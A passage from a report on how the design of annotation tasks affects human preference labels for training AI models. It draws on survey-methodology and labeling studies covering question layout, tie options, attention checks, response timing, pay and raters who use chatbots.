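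In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested a similar change in labeling. They recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. Each person labeled up to 50 tweets, and three people labeled each tweet in each layout. They then trained separate classifiers on each layout's labels, using a small language model called BERT. Each accuracy figure below is the average of a classifier's accuracy on flagged tweets and its accuracy on unflagged tweets, using test labels from all five layouts.

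| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hateful | Accuracy, offensive | Accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
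| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Annotators flagged the fewest tweets when both labels were on one screen. Classifiers trained on these single-screen labels were two to three points less accurate on offensive language than those trained on labels from the four split layouts. The split-layout classifiers also agreed more with one another about offensive language (.86 to .90, where 1 is perfect agreement) than with the single-screen classifier (.68 to .75). For hate speech, the single screen had no clear disadvantage, and its classifier did slightly better than the rest (.806, compared with .794 to .803) on a second measure that ignores how readily a classifier flags tweets.

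Eckman and colleagues call this a clear example of a survey finding that carries over to labeling. The layout clearly changed the labels, but it is less clear that splitting the screen improved them, because nobody knows which tweets were really offensive. Raters may have flagged more tweets on separate screens because they thought about each label, or because people tend to answer yes to yes-or-no questions. Kern and colleagues do not consider any of the five layouts clearly better than the others.

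Kern and colleagues suggest two explanations for the low figures on the single screen. The hate speech button came first, so some raters may have ticked it and moved on without considering the other. That would explain a shortage of "offensive" labels but not of "hateful" ones. Seeing both labels together may also have led raters to dwell on the difference between them. Kern and colleagues acknowledge that a sixth layout with the buttons reversed would have helped. They also suspect that fatigue lowered the quality of labels when raters went through the same 50 tweets a second time. A classifier trained to detect hate speech on data from the last layout in the table, where the hate speech labels came second, needed more data to reach an acceptable standard.

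Splitting a question can also create a new shortcut. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which 1,007 people each labeled 20 tweets as hateful, offensive or neither. One version asked about hate speech first, and about offensive language only if the answer was no. Another asked about offensive language first, and about hate speech only if the answer was yes. Raters who answered a single question covering all three categories labeled 41.3% of tweets hateful and 40.0% merely offensive.

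When the hate speech question came first, the share of tweets labeled hateful rose to 46.6%. When the offensive language question came first, the share labeled either hateful or offensive fell from 81% to 73%. In both cases, raters more often gave the answer that spared them a second question. Motivated misreporting would predict this, but question order alone might also explain it. The 2023 experiment asked everyone both questions about every tweet, so no answer spared them a question.

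Preference raters who give only an overall verdict already make one judgment per screen. A project that also asks about accuracy, tone and safety could give each its own required question. The tweet experiments suggest that this would change the labels, but a developer would need items with known answers to tell whether the labels improved.

### "Don't know" and "no preference"

Survey researchers have long disagreed about offering a "don't know" or "no opinion" option. Opponents argue that people use it to avoid thinking. In *The Impact of No Opinion Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues found that the option appealed most to people with less education and people who put little effort into answering, and that its appeal was greater later in the survey. If the people who would have chosen it had no opinions to report, leaving it out should have made answers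 less consistent over time, but it did not. They conclude that offering the option may prevent researchers from measuring some meaningful opinions.

By contrast, *Dismissing “Don’t Know” Responses to Perceived Risk Survey Items* (2022) argues that people who say "don't know" about health and other risks probably don't know. If so, making them answer would add guesses to the data. Both views could be right about different questions. Someone can usually form an opinion on a tax proposal with a little thought, but thinking harder will not tell them their risk of a disease they know nothing about.

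In the 2022 tweet experiment, half of the raters had a "don't know" option. Eckman and colleagues report that fewer than 3% chose it and that offering it did not affect the overall distribution of labels. They also cite a study in which labelers could mark their answers as uncertain. They did this more often for some kinds of text, and a model trained on the labels performed poorly on the same kinds. These results suggest that such options can provide useful information without encouraging satisficing.

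The low figure for tweets may be weak evidence about preference pairs. Tweet raters could click "neither" as quickly as "don't know", so the extra option saved them no effort. A tie also differs from "don't know" because it can be a considered verdict that two responses are equally good, whereas "don't know" means that the rater has no verdict.

People do use ties much more often. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), graduate students compared responses from Anthropic's data, and 20% of their labels were "no preference". In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,205 comparisons in seven languages, experienced annotators called 13.8% of pairs a tie on overall quality. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous AI models, the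 median tie rate for a pair of models is 11.4%, rising to 21.1% when the two are closely matched.

Raters would choose more ties between closely matched models whether they were voting honestly or satisficing, since close comparisons are also harder. To tell these apart, a researcher could ask raters who chose a tie to pick a side anyway. If the responses seemed equal to them, their picks should match other raters' preferences only about half the time.

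*GenArena* (2026) made a similar comparison with an AI judge of generated images. In cases where people saw a clear winner, the judge called a tie nearly 40% of the time when it had that option, and its accuracy was 54.9%. Without the option, its accuracy on these cases rose to 83.9%. If its other verdicts stayed the same, it picked the right winner in nearly three-quarters of the cases it had called ties. Human raters may behave differently, but it would be worth looking for the same pattern in their data.

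A tie can also hide a missed error. Annotators in *PRIMEAPE* rated the two responses as tied on truthfulness in 72.4% of comparisons. Both responses may have been accurate, or the annotators may have missed errors because they did not look hard enough. Their conditions for checking were reasonable, with average pay of $25 an hour and about 12 minutes per pair. But in that time they also had to judge five criteria and explain each judgment. Tie rates on overall quality ranged from 2.0% in Hindi to 33.5% in Urdu. There were 15 annotators across seven languages, so a few people's habits could explain some of that range.

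Forcing a choice does the most harm when raters break ties using a cue such as length. Some pairs in Anthropic's data give raters no other basis for choosing. *Amulet* (2025) gives the example of "You're welcome!" and "My pleasure!", and calls for a tie label. If 70% of raters choose the longer response in such ties, the reward model learns to give it ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 more reward. NVIDIA's rule that raters should slightly prefer the shorter of two tied responses teaches the model to favor shorter responses, which may be what the company wanted.

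The survey argument against "don't know" is therefore weaker for preference labels. A rater who picks a tie to save effort makes the gap between two responses look smaller, much as a random choice would. Without a tie option, the same rater might choose by length, which would distort the labels more. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) adds that ties are real information, because people do not rank everything they value.

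The developer also has to decide how to count ties. Suppose response A wins 60 votes and loses 20, with 20 ties. Dropping the ties gives A a 75% share, while counting each tie as half a vote for each response gives A 70%. Half votes give the result expected if indifferent raters chose at random, while dropping ties exaggerates the gap between the responses.

A tie option seems worth offering if choosing it takes as much work as choosing any other answer. It also makes sense to separate "equally good" from "cannot judge". *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) used a tie option and a single option for pairs where both responses were bad or the rater could not judge. The second option still mixes two different answers, since a rater can be sure that both responses are bad.

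### Ratings or comparisons

When people rate items one at a time, they can give every item the same score, as about a tenth of respondents did with the 13 qualities in a child. A comparison makes them choose between items, and it may also be easier because they do not have to decide what counts as a 4 out of 5. Many AI developers therefore assume that comparisons produce better labels.

Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this assumption by collecting both ratings and direct comparisons from the same people. They took 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Thirty-three graduate students scored each response in their share of the pairs from 1 to 5, and at another time compared the two responses directly. Two students judged each pair. They were deliberately given no definition of "quality".

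Direct comparisons and ratings produced similar levels of agreement. Two students' preferences matched 59% of the time in direct comparisons and 54% of the time when preferences were inferred from ratings. After correcting for chance, agreement was .40 for comparisons and .38 for ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons were easier or less ambiguous than ratings.

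Individual labels often changed with the format. A student gave the same preference in both formats 60% of the time and reversed it about 12% of the time. The rest were ties in one format but not the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things, partly because, after they removed the most ambiguous items, agreement between formats was lower than agreement within each format.

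That comparison is unfair to the formats, because removing the items on which two students disagreed most is bound to raise their agreement. In the full data, a student's agreement with their own answers in the other format (.50) was higher than two students' agreement within a format. Nobody repeated the task in the same format, so some of the changes may be the ordinary inconsistency of people judging the same thing twice. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that switching from ratings to comparisons did not make raters agree more, and that developers should not treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable.

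Agreement does not establish accuracy, however. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created an independent measure of quality by instructing an AI model to produce "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" answers to 30 legal tasks. Fifty-one practicing lawyers either compared pairs of these answers or scored each one against detailed criteria written by legal experts. The comparisons favored the higher-quality answer 66.9% of the time, and the scores did so 54.2% of the time. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and scoring one answer took a median of 4.7 minutes.

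Much of the comparisons' advantage may have come from length, since the better answers tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues had lawyers repeat 300 comparisons after regenerating the lower-quality answer so that whichever answer had been shorter was now longer. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that part, the 66.9% would fall to roughly 56%, close to the figure for scoring, though length may have contributed to that figure too. A longer legal answer may be better because it covers more exceptions, so favoring length is not necessarily a bias.

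The lawyers' two tasks also differed in that one asked for an overall preference between two answers and the other for separate judgments about a single answer, so the result can't show whether comparing helped or the list of criteria hurt. Yang and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the judgments on single criteria were the same for answers of different quality, so the criteria may not have covered what distinguished the answers. Comparisons are a reasonable default for developers because they are quick, but they seem to do little to stop annotators from judging by length.

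### Separate criteria before an overall verdict

Asking about accuracy before overall helpfulness should counter substitution by bringing the target attribute to mind. In the bread example, a rater who first has to say whether either response contains a factual error has a reason to think about the water temperature, so layout is no longer the only quality in mind at the overall question. Separate questions might also help satisficers, because several small judgments can be easier than one large one, but they make the task longer.

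The order of the criteria could create a new bias. In the dating study, students' happiness ratings were related to their dating lives only when the dating question came first. If a project always asks about tone first, raters might likewise give tone too much weight in their overall verdicts. A similar study about marriage failed to replicate, which makes this less worrying, but a developer can easily guard against it by varying the order of the criteria between raters. Comparing the overall verdicts across orders would also show whether the first criterion had too much influence.

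Separate questions help only if raters answer them separately. *SpeechCritic* (2026) collected preferences between speech samples on five dimensions and overall. An equal-weight sum of the five predicted the majority's overall preference as well as a more flexible model, which was right 92.1% of the time. Raters may have based their overall preference on the five judgments, or they may have formed an overall impression that influenced all five, as Hosking and colleagues suspected of their raters. The paper warns that the fit does not show what caused the overall preference.

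When a rater prefers different responses on different criteria, it suggests that the rater judged the criteria separately. Mikhailov and colleagues found such conflicts in 225 of their 2,205 comparisons (10.2%), so annotators sometimes did this. We can't tell from this rate how often they failed to, because ties on truthfulness and safety were so common that many pairs had little chance of producing a conflict.

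An extra question also can't supply missing knowledge. Hosking and colleagues asked directly about factual errors, and raters still overlooked most of those in assertive responses. The screen has to show something that reveals the error. The annotators in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* saw a reference answer beside the two responses. They were told to judge correctness first and to consider length, fluency and formatting only if the responses were otherwise tied. A rater who can see a reference answer no longer has to guess accuracy from tone, but many open-ended requests have no reference answer.

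Another option is to divide the response instead of the question. *CQA-Eval* (2025) compared judgments of whole answers to clinical questions with judgments of each sentence. Annotators agreed more about correctness when they judged sentences, but not reliably more about other qualities. This may be because a factual claim can be checked by itself, while the value of a warning depends on the rest of the answer. Annotators said judging single sentences was harder when context mattered. The two methods ranked the AI systems differently, and the sentence-level method may have reduced the influence of length. Judging only some of the sentences gave comparable results at half the cost.

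No published experiment appears to have asked some preference raters to judge separate criteria before an overall verdict, asked others for only the verdict, and compared both with known quality. Mikhailov and colleagues compared asking about all five criteria together with asking about them one at a time, but only for AI judges. Separating the criteria made little difference on average, and it reduced the judges' agreement with people when the judges also had to explain their answers. For human raters, separate questions about accuracy look promising when the rater can check the facts, but their effect on the overall verdict is still a prediction.

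### Order, definitions and pretesting

Evidence from labeling firmly supports randomizing the order of items. In the 2022 tweet experiment, raters labeled a middle group of tweets hateful 51% of the time after seeing less hateful tweets and 33% after seeing more hateful ones. If every rater had seen the more hateful tweets first, the dataset would have reflected only the lower rate. Showing each order to half of the raters would give an average of about 42%.

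That average is not necessarily the right answer because, as Eckman and colleagues point out, randomization only prevents one order from affecting everyone in the same way. Randomization also conflicts with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next item for its value to the model. No study here measured whether random ordering improved a trained model, but it is easy to do when an algorithm does not need to control the order.

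Randomizing which response appears on which side also takes little effort. *DramaGrow* (2026), which collected comparisons of AI-written drama, did this and let raters say that two scripts were hard to distinguish. To interpret published preferences, a developer needs to know how the sides were assigned. In *PRIMEAPE*, annotators chose response A in 58% to 64% of judgments that weren't ties on every criterion except safety. They may have favored the first response, or the stronger models may have appeared as A more often.

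Dsouza and Kovatchev could check for this because students also rated the responses individually. Students preferred response A in 43% of comparisons and B in 37%. The A responses also received the top score more often in the individual ratings (23% compared with 16%), so the imbalance probably reflected quality.

Kern and colleagues also suggest varying the layout across raters. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the five layouts and found that the share of tweets labeled offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points across layouts, and the share labeled hate speech 2.7 points. Random sampling of 3,000 tweets would produce a standard deviation of less than one point, so collecting more tweets in one layout would not have revealed most of the uncertainty. Mixing layouts keeps a dataset from depending entirely on one of them, but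 it averages good and bad designs together.

Survey respondents rarely click for a definition, so Eckman and colleagues recommend including definitions in the question. They also recommend keeping the wording at or below an American eighth-grade level (about age 13 or 14). They knew of no research on either recommendation in labeling. The InstructGPT screen put extra information about three of its questions behind links or in pop-up text.

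A preference question could instead read: "Which response would help this user more? A response with a serious factual error is less helpful, even if it is better written." This should help a rater who had taken "helpful" to mean friendly, though it may do less for one who understands the question but judges accuracy by tone. Adding examples also carries a risk, because people tend to leave out less common cases when a survey question lists only common ones. Eckman and colleagues cite evidence that labelers can also rely too heavily on the examples in their instructions.

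Pretesting would help find such problems before labeling begins. Survey organizations can spend weeks or months on cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understood a question and reached an answer, and then try the revised questionnaire on a small group. Without this step, researchers rely on their own sense of how people will understand a question. For an experiment on how wording affects preferences, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) used a vote among its researchers to choose between questions they had proposed, such as "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

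Eckman and colleagues recommend pretesting for labeling, but there seems to be no published comparison of labels collected with and without it. Reiter and colleagues found that trying the questions on a language model first to save money could mislead a developer. Putting both labels on one screen lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by about six percentage points, but raised the share that language models called offensive by nearly three.

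Interviews are better at detecting misreadings than at detecting substitution, because raters cannot report a substitution they never noticed. To catch substitution, the small trial could include pairs in which the more polished response contains a known error. If raters keep choosing the polished response after the wording is clarified, the wording is probably not the problem.

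## Do attention checks, timing, feedback and pay reduce shortcuts?

Clear wording doesn't help raters who don't read it, so developers also test raters' attention, time them, send them reminders or pay them for accuracy. These measures mainly affect motivation. In theory, they should reduce satisficing but do little about substitution, because raters who substitute are already trying.

### Attention checks

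An instructed-response item tells people which answer to give, for example "Choose yellow below". In *Instructional manipulation checks*, Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) introduced a less obvious version. Their check looks like an ordinary question about which sports people play, but the instructions above it tell people to ignore the options and click on the title.

In a paper version, students had to write "I read the instructions" somewhere on the page. Among students with no plans to study psychology, 28.7% failed, compared with 17.5% of those considering it as a major or minor. A third group also had no such plans but was supervised, and 14.0% of them failed. The researchers recruited these groups separately instead of randomly assigning people, but the pattern fits satisficing theory, since interest and supervision should both raise motivation.

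They then tested whether people who fail the check also give worse answers elsewhere. In one task, participants imagined lying on a hot beach while a friend offered to fetch a soda from either a fancy resort or a run-down grocery store. The friend would buy it only if it cost less than the price the participant named. Earlier research had found that people name a higher price for the resort, although the drink is the same.

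Of the 213 participants, 54% passed the check. Those who passed offered an average of $3.04 for the resort's soda and $2.05 for the store's. Those who failed offered $2.43 and $3.05, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and their answers varied much more. In a second experiment, 144 people had to retry the check until they passed before they could start. Those who had failed at first then offered $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's, much like everyone else.

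Careful reading therefore revealed the bias. Participants who offered more for the resort's soda may have considered what a resort would charge instead of what the drink was worth to them. If so, they were using attribute substitution, which continued even after careful reading removed the careless answers, as the theory predicts.

Other results fit the theory less well. *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects* (Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2015 study in which Hauser and Schwarz gave people the sports check either before or after the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers. For example, if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Many people think of 100 minutes, but the answer is 5. People who saw the check first did better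 on the test, and a second experiment found a similar benefit for reasoning about probability.

In 2016, Hauser and colleagues tried the same approach with 798 Mechanical Turk workers and questions known to produce satisficing. Seeing the attention check first did not reduce order effects, non-differentiation, "don't know" answers or acquiescence. When the check came last, 49% of people said the government should ensure adequate housing if that option was listed first, and 36% if it was listed second. The gap was, if anything, slightly wider among people who saw the check first. The analysis included only people who passed the check (93.5%), so it shows little about the least attentive workers.

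These results are almost the reverse of what the theory predicts, since the check reduced intuitive errors but not satisficing. Hauser and colleagues suggest that people who see a trick question learn to expect more tricks. That would make them doubt a tempting answer to a puzzle, but it gives them no reason to rate 13 television shows more carefully. An attention check may therefore warn people more than it motivates them. Preference raters might not benefit, because a pair of chatbot answers doesn't look like a puzzle.

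### Test items with known answers

In 2024, Eckman and colleagues had not seen instructed-response items in labeling, but some projects now use them. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a hate speech project that included about 10 of these checks per 100 items in its qualifying test and 3 per 100 in the main round. Annotators had to pass at least 80% of the checks, and the project excluded an annotator who passed two out of three. With only three checks, an 80% threshold requires passing all of them, and someone who normally passes 90% would miss at least one about 27% of the time.

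An instructed item can only show whether a rater read the instruction. To test judgment, a developer can include an ordinary item with a known answer, often called a golden question. Golden questions are easy to find for a task such as spotting cats in photographs but much harder to write for preferences, because a rater who disagrees with the expected answer may have judged carefully and have different tastes.

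*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* argues that good golden questions have nearly certain answers and look like the rest of the task. Its researchers used a reward model to find such questions, which revealed raters' behavior better than instructional manipulation checks did. For *Play Favorites* (2025), researchers instead created responses designed to deserve low ratings on particular qualities. Average accuracy on these items was over 97% in the final dataset, partly because the project removed people who failed repeatedly and had others redo their work.

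A golden question can detect substitution only if the better response looks worse. Suppose one response is better by 4 on helpfulness, and the two responses differ by 2 on polish. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives these chances of choosing the better response:

| Rater | Better response is more polished | Better response is less polished |
|---|---|---|
| Judges helpfulness | 98% | 98% |
| Substitutes polish | 88% | 12% |
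| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% |

A rater who substitutes polish for quality would look fairly reliable on a test of pairs like those in the middle column. Choosing the pairs with a reward model makes this more likely, because a model that has learned to reward polish will be most confident when the better response is also the more polished one. Pairs like the bread example, where the tidier response contains a serious error, avoid this problem, but they can't establish the right answer on questions of tone.

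### What can response times reveal?

Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*, counted people as speeding if they took less than 350 milliseconds per word, or 3.5 seconds for a ten-word question. They reasoned that most people can't read that fast. But they cite a median reading speed of about 215 milliseconds per word for American college students. A student reading at that speed would finish the question in 2.15 seconds and could answer an easy one before the 3.5 seconds were up. Across their experiments, between 37% and 85% of people who received no feedback were counted as speeding at least once in seven questions, but some of them were probably just fast readers.

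A typical item in NVIDIA's data is about a thousand words long, so the same threshold would require raters to spend nearly six minutes on it. The median student would need a little over three and a half minutes just to read it. But an experienced rater who spots a fatal error in the opening lines of one response can stop much sooner and still judge correctly.

Quick answers can also reflect settled opinions. Zhang and Conrad cite a study in which people who kept their opinion after hearing a counterargument had answered faster than those who changed their minds. Psychologists often explain the link between speed and certainty with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favors one option strongly enough. If v is how strongly the evidence favors the better option, a is how much evidence the person requires, and the noise has a standard size of 1, then

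average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

chance of choosing the better option = sigmoid(2av)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a standard function that levels off at 1. With a and v both equal to 1, a decision takes 0.76 units of time on average and is right 88% of the time. If the better response is more obvious, so that v is 2, the time falls to 0.48 and accuracy rises to 98%. But a weak satisficer who lowers a to 0.755 on the original pair also takes 0.48, and is right only 82% of the time. The two raters would be equally fast, one because the choice was clear and the other because they settled for less evidence.

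A quick label may reflect a strong preference or a shortcut. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) treats faster choices as signs of stronger preferences, while a developer looking for satisficers might discard them. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tested the first interpretation on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI responses, with four labels for each pair. Reward models trained to treat each rater's faster choices as stronger preferences performed poorly. Models that instead used agreement among the four labels to measure preference strength scored 3 percentage points higher than the standard method on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models.

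The response times may have been uninformative because they included the time raters took to judge separate qualities and justify their choices. Developers who want to detect rushing could still compare each rater's times only with that rater's other times, which avoids penalizing people who are always quick. They would also need to allow for practice and the length of each item. But even a well-chosen threshold is unlikely to catch substitution, since a rater can spend six minutes on a pair and still judge it by its layout.

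### Reminders and pledges

Conrad and colleagues also used their threshold to trigger a message telling people that they seemed to have answered very quickly and asking whether they wanted to go back and reconsider. In six survey experiments, people who had sped at least once then sped on 10% to 24% fewer questions if they received the message. A single message worked about as well as repeated ones, and very few people abandoned the survey because of the messages.

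But slower answers were not generally better. One experiment used simple arithmetic questions, such as how many people out of 100 would get a disease if the chance was 10%. With the message, 22.6% of people got at least six of seven right, compared with 22.0% without it. Among people with some college education, the message raised the figure from 16.0% to 22.2%, which Conrad and colleagues attribute to the questions being neither too easy nor too hard for this group. Their explanation is plausible, but the improvement may have been chance, since accuracy was slightly lower with the message among both more and less educated people. Overall, the message slowed people down without clearly helping them, as higher stakes did in the study by Enke and colleagues.

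In the same experiment, the researchers asked half the participants to commit to reading each question carefully, and 99% agreed. Those who were asked sped on an average of 2.0 of the seven questions, compared with 2.4 for those who were not. Among college graduates, the pledge raised the share with at least six correct answers from 26.8% to 38.8%, but it made no significant difference for other participants. Only 6.2% of people who received both the pledge and the message straightlined, compared with about 12% in each of the other three groups.

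Eckman and colleagues propose similar reminders for labelers who click through screens quickly or keep choosing the same answer, but there seems to be no published experiment on their effect. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference-labeling project that relied mainly on extra guidance for annotators. During training, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests, and the project removed anyone who failed two or more. In all, it removed over 350 annotators who had failed several checks.

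Feedback on a golden question could help more than a reminder to slow down. If a rater chooses the tidy response in the bread example, the screen could display a note that water at 70 °C kills yeast. The note would show the rater what they had overlooked, so it might reduce substitution as well as carelessness. It probably wouldn't work for everyone, since many people in the bat-and-ball studies kept their answer even after learning that it was wrong.

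### Pay

*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) compared the effects of pay and clear instructions in an experiment with 307 people who labeled images. Participants received precise rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard. All earned £4.50, and some could earn another £3 for accuracy. That bonus was two-thirds of the basic pay, whereas the expected bonus in the experiment with emissions tables was less than 4%.

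Even so, the bonus improved accuracy by only 3%, while precise rules improved it by 14% compared with the vague standard. The group with both precise rules and the bonus was the most accurate, at about 87%. It also took the longest, averaging 3.4 seconds per image, 32% longer than the group with the vague standard and no bonus.

This suggests that many annotators were already trying and needed to know what to look for. Some of the advantage of rules may come from the study's design, though, because people given a vague standard had to guess where the researchers drew the line. Precise rules are also harder to write for helpfulness than for the content of an image, so rules may have less of an advantage over pay in preference labeling.

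Pay per item can reward shortcuts. Suppose a project pays £0.60 per pair. A careful rater who needs six minutes per pair earns £6 an hour, while someone who clicks at random after a minute earns £36. If 5% of pairs are golden questions and the project removes anyone who fails two, the random clicker fails half of the golden questions, or one in every 40 pairs, and lasts for 80 pairs on average. In those 80 minutes they earn £48, while the careful rater earns £8. Removal is therefore a weak deterrent unless the project withholds payment or the rater values future work.

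Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but it also lets raters work slowly without working carefully. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned preference raters to per-item or hourly pay.

A bonus for passing golden questions ties pay to quality, but raters can adapt to it. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* models this as a game in which the company sets the test and the rater then decides how hard to work. If raters' effort were fixed, the company's risk of misjudging it would fall exponentially with the number of golden questions, n. Because raters can choose their effort with the test in mind, the company's loss compared with an ideal contract shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 to 400 golden questions would cut that loss by a little more than half.

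### Raters who use a language model

A rater can now hand the whole task to a chatbot. This is a form of strong satisficing, because the rater doesn't judge the responses. Using a chatbot to correct the grammar of a written justification is different, since the rater has still made the choice.

The best recent figures on language-model use come from surveys. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones on Prolific, which caters to academic researchers, and on Mechanical Turk. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using language models. They flagged people who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted an answer to every open question, or who admitted to using AI.

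Both figures are uncertain. The Prolific estimate comes from four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been coordinating, or one person may have been running several accounts. Xu and Malkin also could not confirm who had used a language model. In earlier studies they review, an estimated 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used one when summarizing text, and 34% of survey participants reported using one.

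A minimum completion time would not have caught the suspected chatbot users, who took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Language models can also pass typical attention checks. However, only 67.4% of the suspected users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that these participants used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

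Attempts to prevent AI use had mixed results. When a survey on Prolific asked participants not to use AI, the number flagged fell from four in 50 to none, but that could easily be chance. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copy and paste seemed to reduce language-model use, though the estimate was still at least 27.5%. It also appears to have pushed some people into another shortcut, since 29.4% of the responses were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

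Preference raters who use a chatbot would be harder to catch. A rater could copy both responses into a chatbot and click on whichever one it recommends, without pasting anything back. Only a written justification would leave the kind of trace that Xu and Malkin looked for. The chatbot would probably also get most golden questions right. There seem to be no published estimates of how many preference raters do this, and rates from survey platforms may not apply to contractors whom a developer trains and supervises.

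If raters used the same chatbot, their errors would resemble attribute substitution more than random choice, because they would share the chatbot's biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

### The cost of excluding raters

Removing suspected satisficers can change who is represented in the data. Conrad and colleagues found that younger people generally sped on more questions than older people, so a strict minimum response time would remove more younger people. Satisficing theory also predicts that people with less education will fail more checks. Oppenheimer and colleagues found no differences in failure rates by age or gender, but their participants came from a single university, and they warn that a more diverse sample might show some.

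Exclusion also removes careful people by mistake. Suppose that 80 out of 1,000 raters use a language model, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag 64 of the 80 users and 46 of the other 920 raters, so about 42% of the people it flags will not have used one. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing had noticed some that came from language models. Seventeen of the 44 rejected submissions for this reason, but only nine had workers who volunteered that they had used AI, so at least eight rejected work without such an admission.

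Excluding annotators may make the remaining labels agree more without making them more valid. The hate speech project described in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* excluded one annotator who had passed the attention checks but rarely agreed with colleagues about whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively (an average kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance). That person may have been careless, or may have had a different view of what counts as negative. On one comment in the project's pilot, six annotators all agreed that it referred to immigrants but split four to two on whether it was negative. Dropping the person who disagrees most will nearly always raise agreement, whether or not that person is right. Similarly, the 18.6% of verdicts that reportedly changed when Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out inconsistent raters may not have become more valid.

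A developer can test validity by using half of the golden questions to screen raters and the other half to compare those who passed with those who failed. If the better response looks worse in some of the held-back questions, the comparison will also show whether screening removed people who substitute. Expert ratings can also serve as a standard, though sometimes a lenient one. *Play Favorites* counted a rating as accurate if it fell anywhere between the lowest and highest of three expert ratings. If experts gave a response 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, someone clicking at random would be "accurate" 60% of the time.

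Projects could keep many of the raters they would otherwise exclude by letting them retry a failed attention check before they label anything. In the second experiment by Oppenheimer and colleagues, 50 people failed the check at first, but 35 of them passed on the second try and the rest passed eventually. After passing, the 50 gave answers about as good as everyone else's.
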